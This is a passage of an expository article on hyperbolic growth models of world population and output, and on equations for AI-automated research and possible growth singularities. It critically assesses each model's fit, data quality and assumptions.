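The failure of the forecast left the earlier acceleration unexplained, and several researchers looked for equations in which population growth accelerates hyperbolically and then slows down. They added the slowdown to their models after the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, so a good fit to the observed slowdown is weak evidence for any of them. Data from the years after a model was published are a better test.

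The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza made the simplest change, in *The phenomenological theory of world population growth* (1996). On the hyperbola N = C/(T − t), the speed of growth is C/(T − t)², which becomes infinite at T. Kapitza added a constant to the denominator:

dN/dt = C / ((T − t)² + τ²)

He set C at 186 billion, T at 2007 and τ at 42 years, which he related to the length of a human life. Centuries before T, the τ² term is too small to matter and the curve is almost exactly hyperbolic. Close to T, the term prevents division by zero. Annual growth peaks at about 105 million people in 2007 and then declines, and the population levels off near 14 billion. For 2026 these constants give about 8.9 billion, which is 7 per cent too high but overstates the growth since 1996 by more than a fifth.

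Yakovenko applies a similar correction to the population instead of to how fast it grows. His curve for the inverse population, 1/N, falls towards zero in a nearly straight line until about 2000, then turns back up before reaching it. This gives a peak population of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a decline. The World Bank series he uses stood at 8.062 billion in 2023. If it has since risen by about 70 million a year, it has already passed his peak. Kapitza and Yakovenko start from much the same hyperbolic growth but arrive at maxima almost 6 billion apart. The acceleration before 2000 contains little information about where the growth ends, and neither correction explains why people began to have fewer children.

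The political scientist Rein Taagepera supplied more of a mechanism. He made population and technology reinforce each other in a 1976 paper whose title, *Crisis around 2005 A.D.?*, still had a critical date in it. At that point the growth rate had started to fall, although the population was still above von Foerster's curve. The version that levels off came much later, in *A world population growth model* (2014), where Taagepera added the limited space of the Earth. With N in billions, his formula is

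N = 3.83 / [ln(1.28 + e^((1980 − t)/22.9))]^0.70

Long before 1980, the exponential term is very large and the logarithm is close to (1980 − t)/22.9, so the population follows a hyperbola that appears to reach infinity in 1980. As that year approaches, the exponential term shrinks, 1.28 becomes the larger term, and the curve flattens towards 10.2 billion. This is close to the UN's expected peak, but Taagepera fitted the model to data that already included half a century of slowing growth.

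Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues write the feedback as a pair of equations, with K for the level of technology:

dN/dt = a(bK − N)N and dK/dt = cNK

Technology determines how many people the Earth can support, bK, and the population grows towards that number. The model also assumes, as the economist Michael Kremer had in 1993, that more people produce more inventions. If the population stays close to its limit, N is roughly bK, and the second equation becomes dK/dt = cbK². Technology and population then both grow hyperbolically with p = 2. This adds a reason for the exponent to von Foerster's account. Cooperation raises the number of people who can survive, so it no longer has to raise the birth rate directly.

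*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* covers the years 1 to 1973, so it ends before the slowdown had gone far. A related version of the model replaces technology with S, the output per person beyond what bare survival requires. Population and S each grow at a rate proportional to their product, and both become infinite at the same time.

To end the acceleration, Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina brought in education in *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics* (2006). L is the share of people who can read, and literacy, particularly among women, lowers the birth rate:

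dN/dt = aSN(1 − L), dS/dt = bNS and dL/dt = cSL(1 − L)

The population grows at the rate aS(1 − L) and literacy at the rate cS(1 − L). The population's growth rate is therefore always a/c times that of literacy, and since literacy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the population has a ceiling as well. If a and c were equal, a population that was one-fifth literate could grow at most fivefold. The surplus speeds up population growth, but it also supports the schooling that eventually stops that growth. Once everyone can read, N is constant and S grows exponentially at the rate bN, so neither has a singularity.

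## Whether economic history follows a hyperbola

Population growth stopped accelerating because people with rising incomes had fewer children, but their output kept growing. Several economists have therefore asked whether gross world product, the total output of the world economy, follows a hyperbola even though the population no longer does. Nobody measured output for most of history, so economists estimate it for early dates by multiplying a rough population figure by an assumed income per person, usually close to subsistence. These estimates add little to the population figures, so the economic argument starts from the number of people.

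### More people, more inventions

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two older ideas. Malthus held that population expands until output per head falls to subsistence. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon held that a larger population contains more potential inventors. An invention also costs the same however many people use it, so everyone can benefit from each inventor's work.

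Write N for population and A for the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, so output is

Y = A·N^α

where α is between 0 and 1, which means that twice as many workers on the same land produce less than twice the harvest. Output per head is A·N^(α−1), and it falls as N rises. If the population always adjusts until output per head equals the subsistence level, y, then

N = (A/y)^(1/(1−α))

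The population's growth rate is therefore 1/(1−α) times that of technology. Kremer takes one-third as a generous estimate of 1 − α, and at that value a 1 per cent improvement in technology feeds about 3 per cent more people. The second idea makes technology's growth rate proportional to the number of people, gN, where g is research productivity per person. Together they give

dN/dt = (g/(1−α))·N²

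This is the power law with p = 2, which von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted in 1960 without an economic explanation. The exponent depends on how existing technology affects research. If each person adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the population's growth rate is proportional to N^α and p falls to 1 + α, or about 1.67, which still produces a singularity.

Kremer did not expect the population to become infinite. In the fuller version of his model, the population takes time to respond to better technology. Technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so income rises above subsistence, and families above a certain income have fewer children. Like Kapitza and Taagepera, he added the slowdown to his model after real population growth had begun to slow.

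To test the simple version, he compared the size of the world population with its subsequent growth rate in 37 periods, beginning a million years ago. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.91 and 2.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included those after 1960. He advised treating these estimates with caution, because a wide range of exponents fitted almost equally well.

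Kremer's other test compares isolated regions and doesn't use the modern acceleration. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. If people in each region started with the same technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have progressed faster. The table gives Kremer's figures from just before the regions regained contact, with the densities his equation predicts when he sets its constant to match the Old World.

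| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four surviving regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

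That is fairly good evidence for some effect of population on invention, although there are only four regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. It is much weaker evidence for p = 2, because any positive effect of population on invention would produce the same ranking, whether or not the resulting equation had a singularity. The numerical predictions also fit poorly. The equation predicts less than a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas, and matching the Old World's density requires a constant more than six times the one from the world population data.

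### Three exponentials instead of one hyperbola

A sequence of exponentials can look much like a hyperbola over a long time span. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the last two million years into three periods, each with its own constant doubling time. The figures below come from the paper's May 2000 revision.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
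| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Each mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually outweighs the older one. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Each transition has an extra constant that controls how abrupt it is. The transition to farming was sharp, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The transition to industry was so gradual that it was only half complete in 2020. This is why the table's doubling time for industry is much shorter than any the world economy has achieved.

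He fitted these curves to the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of output, after replacing the figures for years before 10,000 BC. The average error was 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the three-mode curve has eight adjustable constants (three growth rates, three sizes and two for the transitions), whereas a hyperbola has at most three. A curve with more constants nearly always fits better, and Hanson did not adjust for this. It is fairer to fit the curves to earlier data and test them on later data. A simple sum of four exponentials, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode curve, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth.

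The two readings of the past imply different futures. A sum of three exponentials has no singularity, and if no faster mode appears, growth settles at a constant rate. But if a fourth mode resembled the earlier ones, its doubling time would be about two weeks, and Hanson thought it could begin within the next century. According to the abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000), the economy grows a few hundredfold in each mode, and each mode is about a hundred times faster than the one before. Each mode would then last about a hundredth as long as the one before, so an endless series of them would take a finite time and produce a singularity. Hanson considered an infinite series quite unreasonable to expect. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether the modern jump in growth came from continuous acceleration or a new mode.

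### A hyperbola with random shocks

Neither a hyperbola nor a sum of exponentials allows for chance. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, and so changes all later growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, includes such shocks in the equation itself. Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, writes the change in world output Y over an instant dt as

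dY = (sY^p + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^p)·dW

The first term is the earlier power law, with s in place of k. It represents the part of output that people reinvest in whatever makes them productive. The second is a steady percentage loss when δ is negative, as people forget skills and tools wear out. The third is a random shock, where dW is a fresh draw at every instant and σ sets the typical size. Without shocks, an economy below a certain size would shrink forever and one above it would reach infinity in finite time, but shocks make either outcome possible from any starting size.

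Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it gives the equation an exact solution. But it also makes the same exponent p govern both how fast the economy grows and how widely it fluctuates, so the model may overstate or understate the role of chance.

His preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one observation every ten years after 1950. They combine population estimates with the economist Angus Maddison's figures for income per head, with an assumed income of $400 a year at the start. The fitted p is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output multiplies by about 3.5. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted equation's predictions.

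From the output of 2019, the equation gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. The median date is 2047. The formulas and probabilities in the paper imply that shocks alone would put nine-tenths of the explosions between about 2039 and 2059. Uncertainty about the constants widens this range, since the median has a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data move it further:

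- The full series from a million years ago gives a median of 2041, or 2060 with annual figures after 1950.
- De Long's output series, which ends in 2000, gives 2022, a date that has passed.
- World population in place of output gives 2175.

The probability that the real economy will avoid an explosion is 1 in 10^69 only if the equation is right at every size, including sizes that no economy has reached. The same equation, fitted to the full series and started a million years ago, gives a 97.8 per cent chance that humanity's output never takes off. It fails completely for output per head. In the typical simulation, output per head becomes infinite before 6600 BC, because a single equation cannot produce both thousands of years near subsistence and a sudden rise.

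Recent growth is also a problem for the hyperbola. When Roodman predicted each observation from earlier data only, output was surprisingly high during the first century of industrialisation and surprisingly low after 1960. In a hyperbolic model, the time left before the explosion is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate, so an explosion in 2047 with p = 1.55 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by only 3.7 per cent a year. Hanson's constants imply just over 5 per cent a year for the same period, so the slowdown counts against his three-mode model as well.

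Output per head in the richest economies has grown at about 2 per cent a year since 1900, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* finds no sign of acceleration. Roodman replies that economists can explain acceleration more easily than steady growth. If technology, capital and population all depend on output, growth in his more general model almost always fades or explodes. Standard theories produce steady growth by assuming that something outside the model, often population, grows at a constant rate. In the United States, however, output per head kept growing at about 1.7 per cent a year while population growth fell from 2.9 per cent in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s.

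He therefore does not rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a temporary departure from the hyperbola. His essay for general readers, Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, adds that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether this one will. The earlier recoveries are a reason not to treat the current slowdown as permanent, but they also make the hyperbola hard to refute, because any slowdown could turn out to be temporary.

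Roodman takes the infinity as a sign, not a literal forecast, that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that growth could accelerate sharply, perhaps through AI, or collapse. In one of his simulations, growth accelerates at first, but output then falls to zero because production uses up natural resources faster than they recover.

### Output and share prices

Johansen and Sornette had already looked for a common date in several series. They used world population and De Long's estimates of output from the year 0 to 1998, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, the S&P index from 1871, and four indices for regions or the whole world from 1920. All these series curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would be a straight line.

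For output and share prices, they fitted the hyperbola to the logarithm of the series, partly to limit the effect of inflation. The series itself then follows e^(1/(t* − t)), which has a singularity at t* but isn't a hyperbola. A good fit of this kind therefore doesn't support the growth exponents that Kremer and Roodman estimated.

The data also did not determine a date. Many curves with different dates fitted almost equally well, so Johansen and Sornette first tried fixed dates between 2030 and 2060 and found acceptable fits throughout. When they instead estimated the date by fitting the simplest curves, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P, and they described such dates as not very reliable. They then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, to account for the large swings around the trend. This gave their date of 2052 ± 10 for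 population, and the same date for the economy.

The agreement between the series is weaker evidence than it appears, because population, output and share prices influence one another and the early output figures are derived from the population figures. Including oscillations also adds constants to the model, which makes a close fit easier to obtain. Johansen and Sornette interpret the fall in population growth after 1970 as the start of the transition that the singularity foreshadows, so under their interpretation both acceleration and slowdown count in favour of the theory.

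### Poor data and a single acceleration

The researcher Ben Garfinkel objects to inferring a coming singularity from such curves because the early figures are largely guesses and because one acceleration, the Industrial Revolution, may account for most of the fit.

The first objection is correct about the data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six long-run population datasets as educated guesswork. The datasets are also not independent. For dates before 1500, Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Kremer and Roodman use it too. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, partly because their authors copied or adjusted one another's figures. One database gives a margin of 100 per cent either way for 10,000 BC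 and 75 per cent for the year 1.

Income is even harder to estimate. DeLong (1998) noticed that population growth and output per head rose together between about 1850 and 1950, and used that relation to infer incomes back to a million years ago. Roodman objects that people were escaping subsistence during that period, so the relation may not hold for earlier ones. His own method has a similar weakness because it assumes that income rises and falls with population. It therefore shows average income falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians believe that survivors in Europe became richer.

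A single error can also affect several studies. Hanson uses an estimate of half a million people for about 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the calculation behind it and found that the stated density and area give 9.65 million. The anthropologist who published the estimate readily agreed that it was probably a mistake.

Kremer answers that random errors would hide a hyperbola, not create one. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth from that date looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow quickly, whereas he predicts that small populations grow slowly. Roodman lowered all his output figures in proportion to their uncertainty and then raised them in the same way, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. These replies address random errors and a general tendency to guess too high or too low, but not errors in the shape of the curve, such as a smooth rise that historians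 drew through centuries for which they had no evidence.

The second objection can be checked against Kremer's own population figures. If p were exactly 2, the growth rate would be the same multiple of the population in every period, so every row of this table would have the same value in the last column.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Average growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
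| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| 1800–1960 | 900 | 0.76% | 0.5% |

The last column varies twelvefold. Between 1000 BC and 1500, the population rose from 50 million to 425 million without any lasting increase in its growth rate. This pattern is closer to Hanson's farming mode than to a hyperbola. The mismatch has little effect on a simple regression, because early growth rates are so low that even an error of several hundred per cent in one of them is small compared with modern rates.

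Kremer had anticipated part of this. He pointed out that growth averaged less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from then until 1600, so it was rising long before industrialization. But the first increase coincides with the spread of farming, so a new growth mode would explain it equally well. His comparison of isolated regions is a better reply because it supports the mechanism without data from the industrial period.

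Evidence against p = 2 is not evidence against every p above 1. With Roodman's exponent of 1.55, the corresponding column would vary less than sixfold. The fit is still poor but clearly better, and the equation keeps its singularity. His statistical test also rejects steady exponential growth, but only at a single rate for the whole of history, which almost nobody defends. The test does not settle the harder question of whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few separate jumps.

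Regional histories could in principle provide independent tests. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen 2015) reports hyperbolic tendencies in regional as well as world output. Roodman decided against a regional analysis because Eurasia dominates the world total throughout and because the figures for the Americas before European contact are too few and too uncertain to support a model.

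### Lists of milestones

A different approach counts turning points instead of people or goods. Theodore Modis, Ray Kurzweil and Alexander Panov each drew up lists of major events in the history of life and civilisation, and found that the intervals between events shrink towards the present. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, analyse two series of this kind. Their events include the origin of the Milky Way, the beginning of life, the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals first appeared, and the emergence of democracy. Dividing one by the interval between successive events gives a rate in milestones per year, and in calendar year t the fitted rates are

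2.054/(2029 − t) and 1.886/(2027 − t)

According to the first formula, the time remaining until 2029 shrinks by nearly two-fifths from each milestone to the next. This implies about three milestones between the start of 2020 and the end of 2026, each supposedly comparable with the Cambrian explosion.

These curves resemble the 1960 population curve, but Bellina and colleagues regard it as a mistake to attribute both to the same process, as some writers have. The number of people follows a hyperbola, whereas in the milestone series the rate follows one and the number of milestones grows only as −log(t* − t), the flattest of the singular curves. They derive this logarithmic growth by assuming that any combination of existing elements can produce a new one, so the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of elements. For population, they count only pairs, which gives p = 2.

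They add that in both cases the infinity appears only when they treat time as continuous. They warn against using the fitted constants for long-range prediction, because the original equations advance in steps and remain finite at every step. Some records of innovation do not accelerate in this way. The number of United States patents, for example, grew rapidly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially afterwards.

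A more basic problem with the lists is that nobody has an objective rule for what counts as a milestone, and people know far more about recent events than about distant ones. If someone picks events from about 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the intervals are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each nine-tenths of the age of the older event. The rate of milestones then follows a hyperbola whose singularity falls on the day the person wrote the list, whatever happened in history. A scholar in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have found a singularity at about 1500. On a scale of billions of years, 2027 and 2029 are almost indistinguishable from the dates when the lists were written.

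## Growth models in which machines do the research

In Kremer's model of population, more people produce more inventions, and better technology feeds more people. That loop weakened once richer families chose to have fewer children. Machines that could do research would restore it, because a society could turn extra income into extra researchers by buying hardware. Computer scientists wrote equations for this loop decades ago, and economists later derived similar ones from growth theory.

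### Solomonoff's community of machines

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the machine learning theorist Ray Solomonoff started from the price of computing. The computing power a dollar could buy was then doubling about every four years. He assumed that doubling the size of the research community would cut this doubling time to two years. Once a machine can do a computer scientist's work, people can enlarge the community by buying more machines.

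Let c be the size of the community, people and machines together, in multiples of the human community. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on machine researchers. Both c and x start at 1. Then

dc/dt = Rx and dx/dt = mcx

In the first equation, spending buys research capacity at the current price. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community. Setting m to 0.1733 a year makes x double every four years when c is 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

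To combine the two, multiply the second equation by R. The right side becomes mc·Rx, and Rx is dc/dt, so R·dx/dt = mc·dc/dt. Adding up both sides from the start gives R(x − 1) = m(c² − 1)/2, and therefore

dc/dt = m(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c the squared term dominates, so the community grows hyperbolically with p = 2. The right side is positive for any positive R, and the blow-up condition holds. The table gives the time to the singularity.

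| R | Solomonoff's figure (years) | Exact solution (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Sandberg repeats Solomonoff's figures, which are all slightly too late. Solomonoff does not explain how he obtained them, but a numerical solution in small steps would err in this direction because it lags behind an accelerating curve. The difference is too small to matter.

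Spending has little effect on the date. Cutting it a hundredfold, from R = 1 to R = 0.01, delays the singularity by only 17 years. Each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long the human community alone takes to make computing ten times cheaper.

Solomonoff also estimated a date for the singularity. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would then have cost 100 billion dollars, and falling prices would reduce that to 100 million in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1 and puts the singularity in 2036, provided that someone has worked out how to make the hardware think. In an afterthought, he wrote that he might have underestimated the hardware cost by a factor of three to ten and overestimated the machine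 size needed by at least as much.

He thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, though he did not expect it to become infinite ("infinity is a bit high"). In his equation, the community takes more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size 14 months before the singularity and a hundred times six weeks before. His hundredfold forecast therefore depends on the equation holding almost to the end, where he expected it to fail.

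Solomonoff recognised that the weak point is the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper. In his equations, the next thousandfold improvement takes no more research than the last. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith that more would be discovered.

### Moravec's equations and Kurzweil's reply

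Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, separated knowledge from the computers that it improves. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. He then compared three ways of producing knowledge:

- People work unassisted at a steady pace, so dW/dt = 1. Speed grows exponentially, as it had under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips.
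- Computers do all the work, so dW/dt = V. Then dV/dt = V², which is hyperbolic growth with p = 2.
- People and computers both contribute, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Speed is then 1/(e^(−t) − 1), with t negative until the singularity at t = 0.

In the mixed case, which is the most realistic, the data might provide little warning of a singularity. Suppose that speed doubles every two years while people do nearly all the research. Fourteen years before the singularity, the mixed curve is less than 1 per cent above the old exponential trend. Three years before, it is about 55 per cent above, and one year before, it is 3.4 times the trend. A long record of steady exponential progress is therefore equally compatible with a nearby singularity and with no singularity at all.

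Moravec considered V = e^W far too optimistic. An improved algorithm and an improved chip multiply each other's effects, but much new knowledge merely makes older knowledge obsolete. He therefore weakened the assumption step by step. The model still produces a singularity if V is e^√W, and even if V is only W², which he justified by supposing that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. When V is W, growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

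Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) settled most of the cases in between and found the boundary that Ord later described in general terms. A singularity occurs if x grows at a rate given by any power of x above 1. It does not occur if the rate is x(1 + log x), but it does if the rate is x(1 + log x)².

In his exchange with Moravec and Vinge the same year, Kurzweil defended the logarithm with an argument about networks. Metcalfe's law is a rule of thumb that a network's value rises with the square of its number of users, roughly as the number of possible connections does. Kurzweil replied that doubling the number of Internet users would not make the Internet twice as valuable to him, and that its value to each person rises more like the logarithm of the number of users. Multiplying this by the number of users, n, gives a total value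 that rises like n·log(n).

The reasoning is plausible for the value of a network, but it is less clear that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that value. Kurzweil's earlier model does not settle this. In it, knowledge and technology drive each other, which alone gives exponential growth, and computing resources also grow exponentially, which makes the growth double exponential. Sandberg asks why those resources should follow a fixed schedule when knowledge presumably helps to create them. If they rose with any positive power of knowledge, the growth exponent would exceed 1 and the model would produce a singularity.

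Kurzweil's other reason was that a finite world cannot contain infinite knowledge. Sandberg reports that the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen applied the same test in 2007. They argued that knowledge can neither become infinite in finite time nor have started from zero at a finite date, and concluded that only an exponent of exactly 1 is plausible. Sandberg objects that their argument requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time. The impossibility of infinite knowledge therefore does not show that the exponent is 1 now.

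### Jones's equation with machine researchers

Solomonoff and Moravec left out the possibility that research becomes harder as it advances. Ord traces several recent models of AI research to an equation that does include it, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant for their productivity. The power λ is usually 1 or less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about 29 per cent if the number of researchers stays the same.

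Solomonoff had suggested that λ might be above 1 for machines. In his view, two scientists gain by talking to each other, but they can share only what they can put into words. Every part of a large machine could have access to the contents of every other part, so he expected a machine with n times the capacity to be far more than n times as productive. The equation allows this, but Solomonoff gave no measurements.

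With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, technology cannot sustain even exponential growth. If β is 0.5, for example, A eventually grows in proportion to the square of time. In Jones's own model, population growth keeps technology growing exponentially. The growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. So if the number of researchers grows at the rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β. Each percentage point of growth in researchers can therefore sustain r percentage points of growth in technology, where r = λ/β is the research returns ratio.

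Now let machines do all the research. Take A to be the computational efficiency of AI, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and C to be the computing power available. Total research labour is then

L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the power law again, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Better algorithms (higher A) leave fewer easy improvements, which lowers the exponent by β, but they also supply more researchers, which raises it by λ. Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had already modeled the same feedback with faster chips.

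Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A would be 0.5. With AI labour it rises to 1.1, and r is 1.2. Both p and r are above 1, and this is no coincidence, because λ − β can be written as β(r − 1), so that

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

Since β is positive, p is above 1 when r is above 1, equal to 1 when r is 1, and below 1 when r is below 1. The reason becomes clear if A grows by 1 per cent. Research labour then also grows by 1 per cent, which can sustain growth in A of r per cent. If r exceeds 1, each improvement more than pays for the next. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, so his figures are not directly comparable with published values of λ/β.)

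p and r cross 1 together, but they measure different things. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2 but p is only 1.05. The singularity would then be twice as far away, given the same starting growth rate.

Even with p = 1.1, growth need not look dramatic at first. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it about once a year, a thousandfold improvement takes about 7 years, compared with 10 at a constant growth rate. A millionfold improvement takes 11 years, compared with 20. The model reaches its singularity after about 14 years, when efficiency becomes infinite, whereas at a constant growth rate it would still be finite.

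If r is below 1, there is no singularity with fixed compute, but the feedback can still speed up growth considerably. For example, if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, r is 0.8. Suppose computing power grows by 30 per cent a year. If AI efficiency had no effect on research labour, the growth rate of technology, A, would settle at 24 per cent a year. With the feedback, research labour grows at the sum of the growth rates of compute and A, and A's growth rate settles at 120 per cent a year. Growth is still exponential but five times as fast, which for many practical purposes matters more than whether the curve has an asymptote.

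The equation also treats labour as the only input to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and that a shortage of either may slow software progress. Suppose instead that research labour contributes four-fifths of the input and a fixed supply of experiments contributes the rest. The exponent λ on labour then falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and p falls from 1.1 to 0.98, so the equation no longer produces a singularity. The singularity could return if more efficient software also reduced the computing power needed for each experiment.

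### Efficiency without intelligence

Ord calls the growth to infinity in this model an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", because the machines become more numerous or faster without necessarily becoming more intelligent. He regards the model as roughly a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that was worthwhile. But it does not model Good's original idea, in which each machine is better at design than the one before. Sandberg had already found in his survey a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and suggested that supplying one might be the most important and hardest problem in the field.

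Efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence, because a computer scientist can count how much computing power a task requires, whereas nobody agrees on a unit of intelligence. But measuring efficiency instead means assuming that quantity can always replace quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) illustrates this assumption with Alec Radford, the lead author of the papers on OpenAI's first GPT models. If research labour is just a quantity to multiply, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. The paper describes this as implausible.

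The objection is strongest when AI systems still lack some ability that research requires. If a system cannot choose promising experiments, more copies of it may only run more bad ones. The objection is weaker once AI can do everything a leading researcher can, because each extra copy then adds a researcher of that standard. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Greater efficiency works like population growth among automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do more kinds of work.

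### Tasks that machines cannot do

Economists had already built models around tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (of the research equation) modeled what happens as capital, including computers, takes over tasks from people. Whether machines only produce goods or also produce ideas largely determines whether the result is a Type I growth explosion, in which output stays finite at every date, or a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

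If machines do all the work of producing goods but none of the research, output is AK, where A is technology and K is capital. If people invest a fixed share s of output, capital grows at the rate sA minus depreciation. With constant technology, growth is exponential. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year for reasons outside the model, sA doubles every 35 years, so the growth rate rises without limit. Output then follows a double exponential but is finite at every date, which makes this Type I.

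Sandberg describes an earlier model by Robin Hanson in which machines replace workers while technology improves at a rate set outside the model. The economy then doubles in months instead of years. Machines can therefore transform an economy without doing research, but in these models output becomes infinite by a finite date only if they do some.

For Type II, the machines' research has to improve the technology that pays for more machines. Let capital perform a share u of production tasks and a share v of research tasks, while the number of people stays constant. In a simple version, output is proportional to A·K^u, and technology improves at a speed proportional to K^v·A^(1−β). If technology stood still, capital would build up until all investment went on replacing worn-out machines, at a level proportional to A^(1/(1−u)). Using this level for K in the research equation gives

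dA/dt proportional to A^(v/(1−u) + 1 − β)

The exponent is above 1 when v/(1 − u) is greater than β. The shortcut ignores the time capital takes to build up, but it gives the same threshold as the full pair of equations. If β is 1 and capital does a third of production tasks, a singularity requires capital to do more than two-thirds of research tasks. If capital does half of production tasks, it must do more than half of research tasks. Under these assumptions, a singularity does not require full automation of either production or research.

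That conclusion depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. In the equations above, ten times as much machine work always raises research output by the same factor, however little human work goes with it. This seems unrealistic for many kinds of research, since a laboratory with unlimited programmers and nobody to design experiments would not keep making discoveries faster and faster.

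Suppose instead that a discovery takes 100 days of work, ten days on each of ten tasks, and that none can be skipped. If machines do nine of the tasks instantly, the discovery still takes ten days, so research becomes at most ten times as fast. If the people freed from those nine tasks all help with the tenth, and the work can be divided evenly among them, the limit rises to 100 times as fast. In general, if people still have to do a fraction h of the work, research can be at most 1/h² times as fast as before.

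Aghion and his colleagues relate this to William Baumol's cost disease. When technology makes some activities far more productive, people spend a growing share of their money and effort on essential activities that have improved little, and these come to limit growth. This may also explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. If machines take on 5 per cent of the remaining human work each year, the ceiling of 1/h² rises by about 11 per cent a year. The ceiling therefore grows exponentially, without a singularity, even though the human share of the work approaches zero.

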